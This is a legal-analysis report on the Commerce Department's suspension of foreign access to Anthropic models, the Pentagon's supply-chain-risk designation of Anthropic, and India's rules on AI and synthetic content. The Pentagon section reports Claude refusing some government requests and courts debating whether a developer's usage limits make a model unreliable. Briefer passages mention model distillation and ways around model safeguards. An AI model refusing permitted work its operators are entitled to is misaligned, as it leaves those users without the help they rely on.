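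Anthropic has a broader defence in theory, because the regulations exclude software that its maker has published. Harvard Law Review called this a "plausible out" for a model in wide use. But the defence is hard to reconcile with the company's main objection, which is that nobody outside it has ever received the model.

### Copying a model through its answers

Commerce could reply that enough of a model's answers amount to the model itself. In distillation, a developer asks a strong model a very large number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. The concern is real, since Anthropic itself has accused Chinese companies of extracting its models' abilities this way.

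Harvard Law Review responded by comparing a chatbot's answers to object code, the form of a program that a computer can run. Programmers write human-readable source code, which a computer then turns into object code. A skilled engineer can sometimes laboriously reconstruct something like the source code from the object code, but the regulations expressly exclude object code from deemed exports. By the same reasoning, the possibility of distillation should not make a chatbot's answers a release of technology.

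That comparison works well for foreign nationals inside the United States. It is less useful for users abroad, because sending object code out of the country can be an export. Commerce would still have to identify something that Anthropic sent, and a few answers are not a copy of the model in any form. Distillation could justify a control on customers who send millions of systematic queries, but it does little to explain why a lawyer's software developer in Canada needed a licence to ask one question.

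### Treating the answers as the export

Rozenshtein raised a theory that avoids the difficulty about release. The Act defines technology to include information "necessary for the development, production or use" of another item, and some software for breaking into computers is already export-controlled. If a model writes instructions that someone needs to build such software, those instructions may themselves be controlled technology, and Anthropic plainly transmits them to the user.

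This is the government's best argument, and it is probably right for some answers. A company that emailed the same instructions to a customer in another country might need a licence, and it is hard to see why having a model write them should matter. But the argument covers only answers of that kind. It does not cover helping a Canadian developer with a form for filing court documents, because nothing in that answer is needed for a cyberattack.

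Lutnick's order instead applied to the models themselves, without identifying particular outputs or the controlled items those outputs would help anyone make. The Harvard Law Review added that most of the outputs did not exist yet, so the government may have been controlling potential access, which the Bureau has said is not a release.

To apply the theory to every answer, Commerce would have to argue that it could not separate the dangerous answers from the rest. Rozenshtein thought a blanket ban would have to rest on that kind of precaution. Loveless, in *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, made the case that if officials believed foreign users could unlock dangerous capabilities, it was prudent to stop access first and settle the technical dispute later. Whether that is reasonable depends on how well Anthropic's filters worked, which the two sides disputed. The argument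 also assumes that a power to control some answers includes a power to stop all of them, and Commerce would need support for that in the text.

### Listing the model, or relying on the Act's purposes

The Bureau could have put the models on its control list. The list has a temporary category, 0Y521, for items the Bureau wants to control before it settles on a permanent entry. Mayer Brown suggested using this category to publish technical limits that would apply to every developer. The Biden administration had already written an entry for the weights of advanced models in its AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, but the Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it was rescinding the rule.

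A public entry on the control list would have been fairer, because other companies could have seen which abilities worried the government. It would also have removed any doubt that the weights are a controlled item, but it would not have turned remote use into an export. A foreign engineer who sends a drawing to an American workshop and gets back a finished part has not received the machine tool that made it, even if that tool is on the control list. The part may need its own licence, which leads back to the theory about outputs.

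Commerce's remaining argument is that Congress wanted the president to keep dangerous capabilities away from foreign militaries, and that a model that finds software flaws is a clear example. The Act's wording gives this argument some support, because "in any manner" is broad and the word "includes" in the definition of export suggests the list may not be complete. A court could accept a new regulation that treated some kinds of remote access as exports.

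But Commerce had not written one. An agency must follow its own regulations until it changes them, and under the existing ones a deemed export requires a release of technology or source code. Lutnick could not amend that definition by writing to one company. Broad purposes also cannot easily override a specific term. In *Learning Resources*, a power to "regulate" imports in an emergency did not extend to taxing them.

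Lutnick did not invoke IEEPA, the emergency statute in that case. The Treasury's sanctions powers under IEEPA reach further in one respect, and Treasury has already used them to restrict some cloud services for Russia. But the statute forbids the president to regulate the exchange of "informational materials", which arguably include a model's written answers.

### Limits in the two provisions Lutnick cited

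Even if using a hosted model is an export, the order had other weaknesses. Section 4817(b)(1) lets Commerce control technology "identified pursuant to subsection (a)" (text on FindLaw). Under that subsection, several departments identify emerging technologies through a process that must include a public notice and comment period. When the Act was new, Akin Gump also read it as requiring this process before the Bureau adds such controls (*The Export Control Reform Act and Possible New Controls*, 2018).

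Commerce does not appear to have put Fable 5, Mythos 5 or frontier models in general through this identification process. Two Democrats and two Republicans in the House asked Lutnick about this on 18 June in a letter released by Rep. Liccardo's office, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026). Commerce can point out that the section expressly lets it impose interim controls by telling a company that it needs a licence, a power that would be of little use if Commerce always had to finish a slow process first. On the most natural reading, though, interim controls cover the time between identifying a technology and publishing a permanent rule, so Commerce would still have to identify the technology first.

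The military-intelligence provision doesn't require that process, so it gave the order better support. But it concerns military intelligence in a defined group of countries that includes China, Russia and Venezuela, while Lutnick's order covered foreign nationals from everywhere. Commerce could argue that a Chinese agency can easily open an account through a company in Germany, and the provision does refer to diversion. Mayer Brown accepted that the models' reported abilities gave some factual basis for the finding of risk, but described a worldwide requirement on these grounds as "without precedent". A court might have upheld restrictions on users whose identity Anthropic could not verify. It would have been less likely to uphold restrictions on Anthropic's own staff, whom the company knew by name, and Lutnick dropped that part of the order first.

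### Why a challenge would have been difficult

These arguments would probably have won an ordinary case under the APA. But Section 4821 of the Act, *Administrative procedure* in the U.S. Code (2024), exempts Commerce's actions under the Act from the APA's rulemaking requirements and its chapter on judicial review, with narrow exceptions. A challenger therefore cannot use the APA to argue that Commerce skipped public comment, reasoned badly or misread the statute.

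The exemption may also make *Loper Bright* less useful to a challenger, because the Supreme Court based that decision on the APA's review chapter, which does not apply here. The government could argue that courts may still defer to Commerce on what "export" means. A challenger would answer that interpreting law was the courts' job long before Congress passed the APA in 1946.

The main remaining challenge is a free-standing ultra vires claim, which after *NRC v. Texas* requires a violation of a specific statutory prohibition. The best candidate for such a violation concerns section 4817's process for identifying emerging technologies. *Leedom v. Kyne* also involved an agency that had skipped a step Congress required. But the statute in that case provided that the labour board "shall not" act without the vote, whereas section 4817 sets out what the process must include and does not specify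 what happens if Commerce ignores it. No provision of the Act forbids Commerce to regulate remote access. IEEPA prohibits regulating informational materials, but that prohibition limits powers under IEEPA, not under the Act.

The government could also argue that section 4821 bars all review, but courts have read similar language less strictly. In *United States v. Bozarov* (1992), a federal appeals court upheld a comparable exemption in the previous export statute, partly because courts could still hear constitutional claims and claims that the Secretary had exceeded delegated authority.

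Anthropic might have done better with a due process claim. In *Ralls v. CFIUS* (2014), the appeals court in Washington considered a presidential order that made a Chinese-owned company sell wind farms near a naval site in Oregon. The statute barred review of the president's decision, but the court held that the company had a right to see the unclassified evidence and respond to it. Anthropic said the letter gave no specific details of the government's concern. If it had won on that ground, Commerce would have had to explain its reasons but could then have issued the same order again.

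A company could also ignore such a letter and argue in its defence that it had exported nothing. The government would then have to prove an export. Few companies would take the risk, since individuals who wilfully violate the Act face up to 20 years in prison.

In any of these cases, judges would have been reluctant to second-guess the finding that the models were dangerous. The Supreme Court said in *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010) that the executive's assessment of national security facts deserves deference. Officials have less claim to special knowledge on the legal question of whether a chatbot's answer is an "export", but a judge who worries that the models are dangerous may be slower to conclude that the law doesn't cover such answers.

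Anthropic negotiated with officials almost daily, while Legion sued in Washington on 23 June. Legion said that losing Fable 5 had done it "immediate, irreparable and existential" harm, according to The Star's *Anthropic customer sues US over losing access to Fable AI model* (2026). It asked the court to vacate the order, arguing that Commerce had exceeded its authority under both the Export Control Reform Act and IEEPA, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026). Lutnick withdrew the order a week later.

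No court ruled on whether the order was lawful. Once Legion had its access back, the government could argue that there was nothing left to decide. Legion could have cited *FBI v. Fikre* (2024) in reply. In that case, the government took a man off its No Fly List and then tried to end his lawsuit, but the Supreme Court let the case continue because the government had not shown that it wouldn't put him back on. Commerce also left open the possibility of further restrictions when Kessler told Congress in July that AI companies now know the Bureau has "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models".

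### What a lawful power to halt a model would need

Anthropic agrees that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but it objected to the lack of a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Rozenshtein likewise concluded that Congress must set the standards if the government wants to switch frontier models on and off.

Congress would do better to tie such a power to a model's release than to its export. Export law made the order depend on nationality, which has little to do with the danger. An American criminal who gets working attack software from a model is as dangerous as a foreign one, yet the order did not forbid Anthropic to serve Americans. They lost access only because Anthropic could not tell them apart from foreign users. The Remote Access Security Act would fix the problem with hosted models but would still make restrictions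 depend on nationality.

The trigger should describe a capability and a failure to contain it. For example, the agency might have to find that a model substantially helps people attack critical infrastructure, that its safeguards do not reliably prevent this, and that the same help is not available elsewhere. The four House members asked Lutnick about that last point, because suspending one model achieves little if others on the market can do the same work. After the order, Anthropic proposed a scale for rating ways around a model's safeguards that takes into account how much they add to existing tools and how easily someone could turn them into an attack. A company with its own models at stake should not write the legal test, but an agency could use similar measures.

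The agency would have to put its findings in writing, with any classified evidence in a separate section. In June it was unclear even who had assessed the risk. Kessler said the decision was based on an evaluation of the models, but that another part of Commerce, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, was responsible for assessing them.

Written findings would also help a court judge whether a narrower order would have been enough. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) criticised the lack of proportionate remedies. An agency could order a developer to block one type of request or limit a model to verified customers, as Lutnick in effect did with Mythos 5 on 26 June, and suspend the model only if those measures failed.

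Requiring advance notice is harder, because a warning period might give attackers time to exploit the weakness. According to David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, officials first asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and it refused. Anthropic said it had received only verbal evidence. Lutnick's requirement applied "until further notice". A statute could let the agency act immediately but make its order expire after, say, 14 days unless the agency had given the developer the evidence, heard the reply and renewed the order.

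Finally, the developer would need a right to a prompt review by a court that can see the classified evidence and apply the ordinary test of whether the agency acted within its statute. A judge who misunderstood the technology could sometimes put a dangerous model back in use. The temporary order would reduce that risk by giving the agency time to prepare its case.

President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 does not provide such a process. It directs agencies to set up a voluntary arrangement that lets developers give the government access to new models up to 30 days before release. When Representative Ami Bera asked what authority would make the next company take part, Kessler pointed to the Bureau's existing tools, so the voluntary arrangement relies partly on the threat of another letter like the one to Anthropic.

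## The Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply-chain risk

In early March 2026, three months before the Commerce Department's letter about Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated Anthropic a "supply chain risk". This barred its AI model Claude from sensitive military systems and from other companies' work on them. Hegseth used two procurement statutes, and Anthropic had to challenge the designations in different courts. In August a federal judge in California ruled that the designation under one statute was unlawful, but in September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under the other.

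Hegseth's order named only Anthropic. It set no general standard for AI models, and other developers could still sell to the Pentagon. But the courts had to decide whether a developer's limits on what its model may do can count as a security risk under statutes from 2010 and 2018. Every major developer limits its models in some way, so the answer matters to any that wants government work.

### The dispute over Claude's limits

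American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic let military users do things its ordinary customers could not, including offensive cyber operations. But its terms prohibited the mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a system could pick and attack targets by itself.

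That autumn the Pentagon asked Anthropic to allow Claude "for all lawful uses". Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, agreed to drop most restrictions but not the two on autonomous warfare and surveillance. He argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare, and that AI made possible kinds of surveillance that existing law did not anticipate. In January 2026 Hegseth ordered the department to put "any lawful use" into every contract for AI services.

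At a meeting on 24 February he gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Amodei refused publicly on 26 February.

The next afternoon President Trump posted an order on social media telling every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. About an hour later Hegseth posted that he was directing the designation, and that no company doing business with the military could "conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic". Emil Michael, the under secretary who had been negotiating with Anthropic, produced a four-page risk memo the following Monday, and Hegseth signed the designation a day later. The Pentagon then told its units to remove Claude within 180 days.

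### The two statutes

Nobody disputes that the Pentagon may choose another AI supplier. The two statutes also let officials keep a supplier out of other companies' work for the government, without the usual procedure for barring a contractor. Lawfare found only one publicly reported use of these powers, in September 2025, before the designation of Anthropic.

| | 10 U.S.C. 3252 | 41 U.S.C. 4713 |
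|---|---|---|
| Origin | Defence legislation for 2011 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Who may use it | The Secretary of Defense | The head of an agency |
| What it allows | Excluding a supplier from national security systems, such as those for intelligence, command or weapons | Excluding a supplier from the agency's contracts and subcontracts for information technology |
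| Definition of the risk | That an "adversary" may sabotage a system, "maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" it | That "any person" may sabotage a product, "maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate" it |
| Written findings | Exclusion is necessary for national security, and less intrusive measures are not reasonably available | The same |
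| Other safeguards | Consultation with officials, and a notice to Congress discussing the less intrusive measures considered | Notice to the supplier and a chance to respond first, unless an urgent national security interest requires delay |
| Where to sue | A federal district court, under the APA | Only the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, within 60 days |

### The California judgment

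On 26 March, Judge Rita Lin issued a preliminary order blocking the section 3252 designation and the government-wide ban. In her final ruling on 27 August, she decided almost every claim in Anthropic's favour.

Hegseth's ban on commercial activity was the easiest part of the case to decide. The government conceded that no statute allowed him to forbid defence contractors all dealings with Anthropic, and argued that he could not have meant what he posted. Judge Lin read the post literally. It told companies to comply immediately, and the Pentagon could enforce it by quietly declining to hire those that did not.

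Michael argued in a memo that Anthropic's restrictive terms gave it an "operational veto" and so met the definition of a supply-chain risk. Lin held that section 3252 covers covert acts and hacks by an adversary, not an openly stated position on contract terms. A 2010 Senate report supported her reading, as it described a danger from counterfeit parts and malicious code. The government also argued that a company so hostile might later turn to sabotage, but Lin found that nothing in the evidence suggested this.

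Hegseth had also skipped required steps. He stated that less intrusive measures were unavailable, but nothing showed that anyone had considered any, and his notices to Congress did not discuss them. The Pentagon's regulations required a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael, who oversaw research and engineering, had written it instead.

Lin also found the decision arbitrary. The memo warned that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during an operation, but Anthropic submitted evidence that it cannot access a model once the Pentagon has installed it. The government did not rebut this evidence and instead argued that Anthropic might secretly corrupt a future version, a risk that exists with any AI supplier. On 4 March, the day after Hegseth signed the designation, Michael emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal. Lin concluded that the stated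 reasons were probably a pretext.

On free speech, the government said it had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, but Lin held that it had retaliated against public criticism. Michael had written in a memo that the risk had grown because Anthropic was behaving in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". The government usually has more freedom to respond to its contractors' speech than to the general public's, but Lin thought a permanent ban across the government and a boycott by private companies went well beyond managing a contract.

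Lin also found that the government had violated due process, because Anthropic had no chance to respond before it lost its eligibility for federal work. She relied on *Hesai Technology v. Department of Defense*, a D.C. Circuit decision from nine days earlier about a firm that the Pentagon had labelled a Chinese military company. Unless there is a particular need for urgency, the government must first disclose its unclassified evidence and let the company answer. Given that chance, Anthropic could have corrected the mistake about its access to installed models.

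Lin decided to cancel Hegseth's directive and the designation, and to issue a permanent injunction. The government had asked her to leave both decisions in force while it corrected any errors, but she refused because Hegseth had exceeded his authority under the statute and had not followed its procedure. The injunction was needed because cancelling his decisions would not stop other agencies from carrying out the president's order. Agencies can still end their contracts with Anthropic by lawful means.

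### Why the ultra vires claim failed

Anthropic lost its claim that President Trump had no power to order every agency to stop using its products. The Administrative Procedure Act does not cover presidents, so Anthropic brought a free-standing ultra vires claim based on the constitutional separation of powers. It relied on *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952), in which the Supreme Court blocked President Truman's seizure of steel mills because a president's order needs authority from Congress or the Constitution.

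Under *Dalton v. Specter* (1994), a president does not violate the Constitution merely by exceeding the authority a statute gives him. Anthropic had mentioned four procurement statutes but had not sued for a violation of any of them, so it had to show that the president clearly lacked any constitutional authority of his own for the order. Lin held that its brief references to the statutes and to Congress's control of spending were not enough.

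This is consistent with her finding that the designation violated section 3252. That statute limits the Secretary, and the APA allowed Anthropic to challenge his decision on the ordinary ground that it exceeded his powers, but Anthropic could not bring such a challenge against the president.

The loss did Anthropic little harm, because Lin had already held that the president's order violated the company's rights to free speech and due process. She also ruled that the Pentagon and eight other agencies had broken a section of the APA that forbids sanctions and orders without legal authority. But a future president who gave a company a fair hearing and then issued the same order in neutral language would be much harder to stop.

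### The D.C. Circuit's ruling

In April the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the designation under section 4713 while it considered the case. The three judges said the petition raised "novel and difficult questions", as quoted in NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*. But they were reluctant to manage how the military obtained AI while the United States was at war. They weighed this concern against the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company", according to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

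On 25 September the same judges upheld the designation by two votes to one in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the majority opinion, joined by Judge Neomi Rao. He began from Anthropic's own account that it trains Claude to refuse some tasks. Those restrictions had more than once stopped the model from doing what government users asked, and there had been a dispute over whether Anthropic's terms allowed the use of Claude in a military operation abroad. Katsas concluded that the Pentagon had good reason to doubt whether Claude would perform as needed.

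He could count this as a supply-chain risk only by reading "manipulate" as not implying trickery. CCIA, a technology trade group that supported Anthropic in the case, gives his definitions in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026). To manipulate is "to skillfully arrange, operate, or control", and to deny is "to decline to grant or allow". Under those definitions, a supplier creates a risk by controlling what its product does, so Anthropic could be a risk because of "*what* Anthropic does, not *why* Anthropic does it".

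A practical argument supports this reading. If a model refuses a lawful task during an operation, the soldier using it loses the same help whether the developer acted from malice or from principle. Thayer (2026), who filed a brief supporting the government in Washington, made a similar argument against the California judgment in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*. Thayer wrote that a supplier that reserves control over lawful military uses of an essential system creates uncertainty for the people who depend on it.

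Judge Karen Henderson dissented, concluding from the statute's text and legislative history that Congress was concerned with "nefarious actors" who use deception to subvert government systems. She objected that the majority's definition makes a contractor a risk as soon as it is willing and able to enforce limits that the Pentagon considers unreasonable. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, likewise criticised the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's statements described a different threat.

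Suppose a company sells the Pentagon a drone under a contract stating that it will not fly above 400 feet. Under Katsas's definitions, the company controls the drone's operation and declines to allow higher flight, so the company may be a supply-chain risk. Under Henderson's, the limit is a known feature of the product, and a buyer who dislikes it can buy another drone.

The wording of section 4713 partly supports both sides. Congress wrote "any person" in 2018 where it had written "an adversary" in 2010, so the section can cover an American company with no foreign ties. Congress also attached "maliciously" to only one item in the list, which suggests the others don't require malice. But "otherwise manipulate" follows sabotage and malicious functions, and courts often read a general phrase at the end of a list in light of the items before it. If the phrase covered every form of control over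 a product, the word "maliciously" would be almost redundant. Henderson's reading seems somewhat better for that reason, and because it leaves the Pentagon free to reject a product it considers too restricted.

The majority's reading leaves two main limits on the Secretary, who must still find that exclusion is necessary and that no less intrusive measure would suffice. Anthropic's lawyer told the judges in May that the government could simply stop buying Claude, according to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). The government had answered the same point in California by saying that Anthropic could still reach military systems as another company's subcontractor. That is a fair reason to go beyond an ordinary refusal to buy, though Lin noted that Michael never mentioned it in his memo.

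Katsas also rejected the constitutional claims. In his view, the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term, not for supporting AI regulation. On due process, he held that the Pentagon had promptly told the company its decision and reasons and given it a fair chance to object.

### Why similar facts produced opposite results

Differences between the statutes explain much of the difference between the California and Washington cases. Section 3252, at issue in California, required the government to show that Anthropic was an "adversary", while section 4713, at issue in Washington, did not. Section 3252 also uses the word "subvert", which suggests hostility more strongly than "manipulate", the word in section 4713. A judge could therefore consistently hold that an American company's openly stated restrictions fall under section 4713 but not section 3252. The procedures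 also differed, since section 4713 expressly lets an agency postpone notice in an urgent case.

The judges' readings of the statutes determined how much deference to the Pentagon mattered. Neither court let the Pentagon decide what its statute meant. Katsas gave the department "more deference" on its assessment of national security, while Lin said that the designation would fail even under the most deferential review. Under Katsas's definition, Anthropic's admitted restrictions already counted as a form of manipulation. What remained was mostly a prediction about how much harm they could do, and courts rarely reject such predictions from the military. Under Lin's definition, the government needed some reason to suspect covert sabotage, and it had none that she could defer to.

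The two courts weighed many of the same events differently. The clearest example of Claude refusing a government request came from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in 2025. Lin considered it a minor problem because the agency had been using the ordinary commercial version and Anthropic had worked to fix it. She also noted that Amodei had told the Pentagon, before it acted, that Anthropic had no objection to the use of Claude in the disputed military operation. Katsas thought the refusals and that dispute showed why the Pentagon could not be sure of the product. Anthropic cannot reach a model once it is installed, which answers the fear of a shutdown during an operation. But that does little to address Katsas's concern, because any restriction Anthropic trains into Claude remains in the installed model.

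Lin was also reviewing a broader set of actions, including a ban covering agencies with no role in defence and a boycott that the government could not defend, both announced in angry posts. These made retaliation easier to see. The D.C. Circuit was reviewing only the exclusion of Claude from the Pentagon's supply chain, which looks more like an ordinary choice of supplier.

The courts' disagreement over the Constitution is harder to explain in these ways. The Pentagon relied on the same dispute for both designations, and a statute that permits delayed notice cannot override due process. The finding of urgency is also open to doubt. The Pentagon planned to keep using Claude for up to six months, partly because replacing it would take time, so waiting a few days for Anthropic's reply would have added little risk. Anthropic (2026) said in its brief to the D.C. Circuit that it did not receive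 the formal determination until 19 March, more than two weeks after Hegseth made it.

### The request for rehearing

On 13 October Anthropic asked the three judges to reconsider their ruling, or the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without any evidence of bad motive, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). It also argued that Hegseth had skipped the notice Congress required, and that the ruling conflicts with earlier decisions and with Lin's decision.

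The court had not ruled on the request by 20 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thought that the full court would probably take the case because it had reversed three major rulings in favour of the executive since 2018. Three cases are weak evidence, but a rehearing is also more likely than usual because the judges were split and the majority's definition was broad.

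The two judgments can both apply for now. Under section 4713, the Pentagon may keep Claude out of its own systems and out of contractors' work for it. Lin's judgment bars the Pentagon from relying on section 3252 or enforcing the boycott, and bars other agencies from carrying out the president's ban. The government had already appealed Lin's preliminary order from March to the Ninth Circuit, which paused the appeal at both sides' request until the ruling in Washington.

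## India's ministry rules on AI models and synthetic content

India's Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology has regulated AI mainly through rules and advisories under the Information Technology Act 2000. Parliament passed the Act to give legal force to electronic records and signatures, and later added provisions on online content. In March 2024 the ministry told companies to get government permission before releasing unreliable AI models, but dropped the demand two weeks later. That September the Bombay High Court struck down one of the ministry's rules on online content, partly because it went beyond the Act. The ministry's 2026 rules on AI-generated images, audio and video face some of the same objections.

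### What the Act lets the government do

Section 87 of the Act lets the central government make rules to carry out the Act, and lists subjects the rules may cover. The government must lay the rules before Parliament for 30 days, as the digital rights group SFLC.in points out. A rule that goes beyond the Act is void, a principle the Supreme Court confirmed in *Indian Express Newspapers v. Union of India* (1985).

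The ministry's rules on AI depend largely on section 79, which normally protects intermediaries from liability for what their users post. Intermediaries are services, such as Facebook and X, that store or transmit other people's content. To keep their immunity, they must exercise due diligence and follow guidelines that the government prescribes. They also lose immunity for an unlawful post if they fail to remove it "expeditiously" after the government notifies them of it.

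If someone posts a fake video of a shopkeeper selling stolen phones, the shopkeeper can sue only that person, unless the platform has ignored the rules. In that case, the shopkeeper may be able to sue the platform too. Losing immunity is therefore a serious threat to a company that hosts millions of posts a day, even though it is not a fine or a ban.

Section 69A separately lets the government order platforms to block content. It can do so only on listed grounds, such as national security and public order, and must follow a procedure set out in rules from 2009.

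### The permission requirement of March 2024

On 1 March 2024, shortly before a general election, the ministry sent platforms an advisory about AI. It wrote that offering "under-testing / unreliable" AI models to Indian users "must be done so with explicit permission of the Government of India", as quoted in LatestLY's *Seek nod before launching AI models in India*. According to the Internet Governance Project's *Unpacking India's new AI advisory* (2024), the ministry also wanted labels and pop-ups warning that a model's output might be wrong, and metadata to make AI-generated content traceable. The advisory came after Google's Gemini answered a journalist's question about Prime Minister Narendra Modi. The law firm Fox Mandal read the permission requirement as applying to large platforms, not start-ups.

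The main legal objection was that no provision supported the requirement. IAPP's *India's foray into regulating AI* explains that an advisory is not a binding rule under Indian law. The law firm King Stubb & Kasiva said that no provision made immunity conditional on following the ministry's advisories, and it thought platforms that complied did so to manage risk.

The ministry would have had trouble defending the requirement even if it had issued it as a formal rule. Section 79 deals with responsibility for other people's content, while a permission requirement controls whether a company may release a product at all. Parliament knew how to require a licence, because the Act expressly requires one for companies that issue electronic signature certificates. It has no similar provision for software that generates text or images. The ministry could argue that due diligence includes taking care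 with an untested model that might produce unlawful content, but that argument would support a warning label much better than a power to refuse permission.

Aravind Srinivas, chief executive of the AI company Perplexity, called the advisory a "bad move by India", according to IPRMENTLAW (2024). On 15 March the ministry replaced it with a version that still asked for labels but no longer required permission. Nachiappan (2024), in *India's Nimble AI Approach*, treated the quick withdrawal as a sign of the government's agility. No court ruled on whether the ministry could have enforced the original.

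In March 2026 the ministry proposed to make such advisories binding. Under draft Rule 3(4), platforms would have to comply with the ministry's advisories, directions, codes of practice and similar documents to keep their immunity. ThePrint's *Comply or lose safe harbour* (2026) noted that platforms could previously contest advisories or delay acting on them without consequence. The ministry called the changes "clarificatory and procedural in nature" in a notice reproduced by TaxGuru. The Internet Freedom Foundation, a digital rights group, replied that the changes "are not anchored to the rule-making powers" of the Act, as quoted in ThePrint.

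The foundation has the better argument, because a power to make rules that Parliament can examine does not obviously include a power to make a rule that lets officials add further conditions by letter. SFLC.in objected that advisories go through no comparable process. The ministry does not appear to have finalised the draft as of early December 2026. Even if it does, a new demand for permission to release AI models would need some basis in the Act.

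### The fact-check unit and *Kunal Kamra*

*Kunal Kamra v. Union of India* is the clearest Indian decision on the limits of the ministry's power to set conditions for platforms' immunity, though the rule at issue covered online content, not AI.

In April 2023 the ministry amended its 2021 rules for intermediaries to provide for a government fact-check unit. The unit would identify "fake or false or misleading" information about the "business of the Central Government", and platforms would have to make reasonable efforts not to host it. A platform could lose its immunity if it left up a post the unit had flagged, as the law firm Majmudar & Partners (2024) explains. The comedian Kunal Kamra, the Editors Guild of India and an association of magazines challenged the amendment in the Bombay High Court.

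The two judges who heard the case disagreed on every aspect of it. On 31 January 2024 Justice G.S. Patel held the amendment invalid because it let the government decide what was true about its own affairs. Justice Neela Gokhale upheld it and thought the challenge premature because it rested mainly on fears of misuse, according to Supreme Court Observer's *SC issues notice in Union's appeal on IT Rules 2023*. The case went to a third judge, Justice A.S. Chandurkar, and in March the Supreme Court barred the government from operating the unit until he ruled.

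At an interim hearing before Chandurkar, the government's lawyer called the amendment the least restrictive way to deal with false information. He said a platform could keep its immunity by adding a disclaimer to a flagged post, and that the government would use section 69A only in extreme cases. The challengers answered that the rules did not provide for disclaimers. Chandurkar's interim order in the Bombay High Court, *Kunal Kamra And Others Vs Union Of India And Others* (2024), records both arguments.

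Chandurkar agreed with Patel on 20 September 2024. Six days later, the Bombay High Court formally struck down the amendment in *Kunal Kamra v Union of India* (2024).

### Lack of power and constitutional rights

Most of Chandurkar's conclusions concerned constitutional rights. He found that the amendment violated the rights to equality, to free speech and to carry on a trade or profession. He also found that the words "fake or false or misleading" were vague and overbroad, and that the restriction was disproportionate. He thought it would have a chilling effect on platforms, which might remove lawful posts to avoid risk.

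He separately concluded that the amendment was ultra vires the Information Technology Act. The challengers had argued that the rule went beyond section 87 because "business of the Central Government" could cover anything the government does. Sabrang India's *Bombay HC curbs union govt control over online content* links the court's finding to section 79, because the rule did not fit that section's conditions for immunity.

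The government's difficulty with section 79 stems from *Shreya Singhal v. Union of India* (2015), in which the Supreme Court held that a platform loses immunity for refusing to remove a post only if the post falls within the constitution's permitted grounds for restricting speech. These grounds include public order and defamation, but a post can be misleading without disturbing public order or defaming anyone. The ministry would have bypassed the Court's limit by taking away immunity for misleading posts.

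Gokhale avoided this problem by reading the amendment as covering only posts that also fell within the permitted grounds. Chandurkar refused to save the amendment by reading it narrowly. The disagreement suggests that the findings on power and free speech were not wholly independent, since both depended on which posts the constitution lets the government restrict. Patel's Bombay High Court opinion is more than 140 pages long, but he dealt with excess of power under the Act in a page or two, in a chapter on equality.

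If the only finding had been that the ministry lacked power, Parliament could have amended the Act to authorise a fact-check unit. But the constitutional rights bind Parliament too, so a statute in the same words would probably also fail. The finding on power may matter more for AI rules that restrict speech less directly, because it supports the argument that the ministry cannot use the conditions for immunity to create a restriction that has no basis in the Act.

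The government appealed, and on 10 March 2026 the Supreme Court agreed to hear the case before three judges. It refused to suspend the Bombay judgment, so the amendment remains struck down. The judges also said they would lay down principles for curbing online misinformation. The appeal appears still pending as of early December 2026.

### The 2026 rules on synthetic content

The ministry issued its next major amendments on 10 February 2026, and they took effect ten days later. They cover "synthetically generated information", which is defined in a new Rule 2(1)(wa). According to LawStreet Journal, the term roughly means audio, images or video created or altered with a computer so that they appear real and show a person or event convincingly. The definition excludes routine editing and changes that make content more accessible. It also doesn't cover a chatbot's written answers.

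The main duties are:

- Platforms must label synthetic content prominently, and the labels must be permanent, according to DW.
- Large social media platforms must ask users whether a post is synthetic and use technical measures to check the answer, as Chambers and Partners' *Government notifies Information Technology Amendment Rules 2026* explains.
- Platforms must remove unlawful content within three hours of a court order or government notice, instead of 36.
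- Large platforms must use automated tools to find and remove exact copies of content that they have already restricted under a legal order.

The shorter deadlines cover all content, not only AI-generated posts, according to LexisNexis' *What has government laid down on AI labelling?* (2026). In the earlier example, the platform would have to ask whether the video of the shopkeeper was synthetic, check the answer and label the video. If an official then notified the platform that the video was unlawful, the platform would have three hours to take it down.

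### Whether the 2026 rules go beyond the Act

The ministry cited its general rule-making power in section 87(1) and two of the subjects listed after it. One is the procedure for blocking content under section 69A, and the other is guidelines for intermediaries under section 79. The ministry also presented part of the change as a clarification that "information" in the existing rules includes synthetic content, according to Bar & Bench's *Centre amends IT Rules to regulate AI generated content* (2026). On this view, the government has applied platforms' existing duties to a new technology without claiming a new power.

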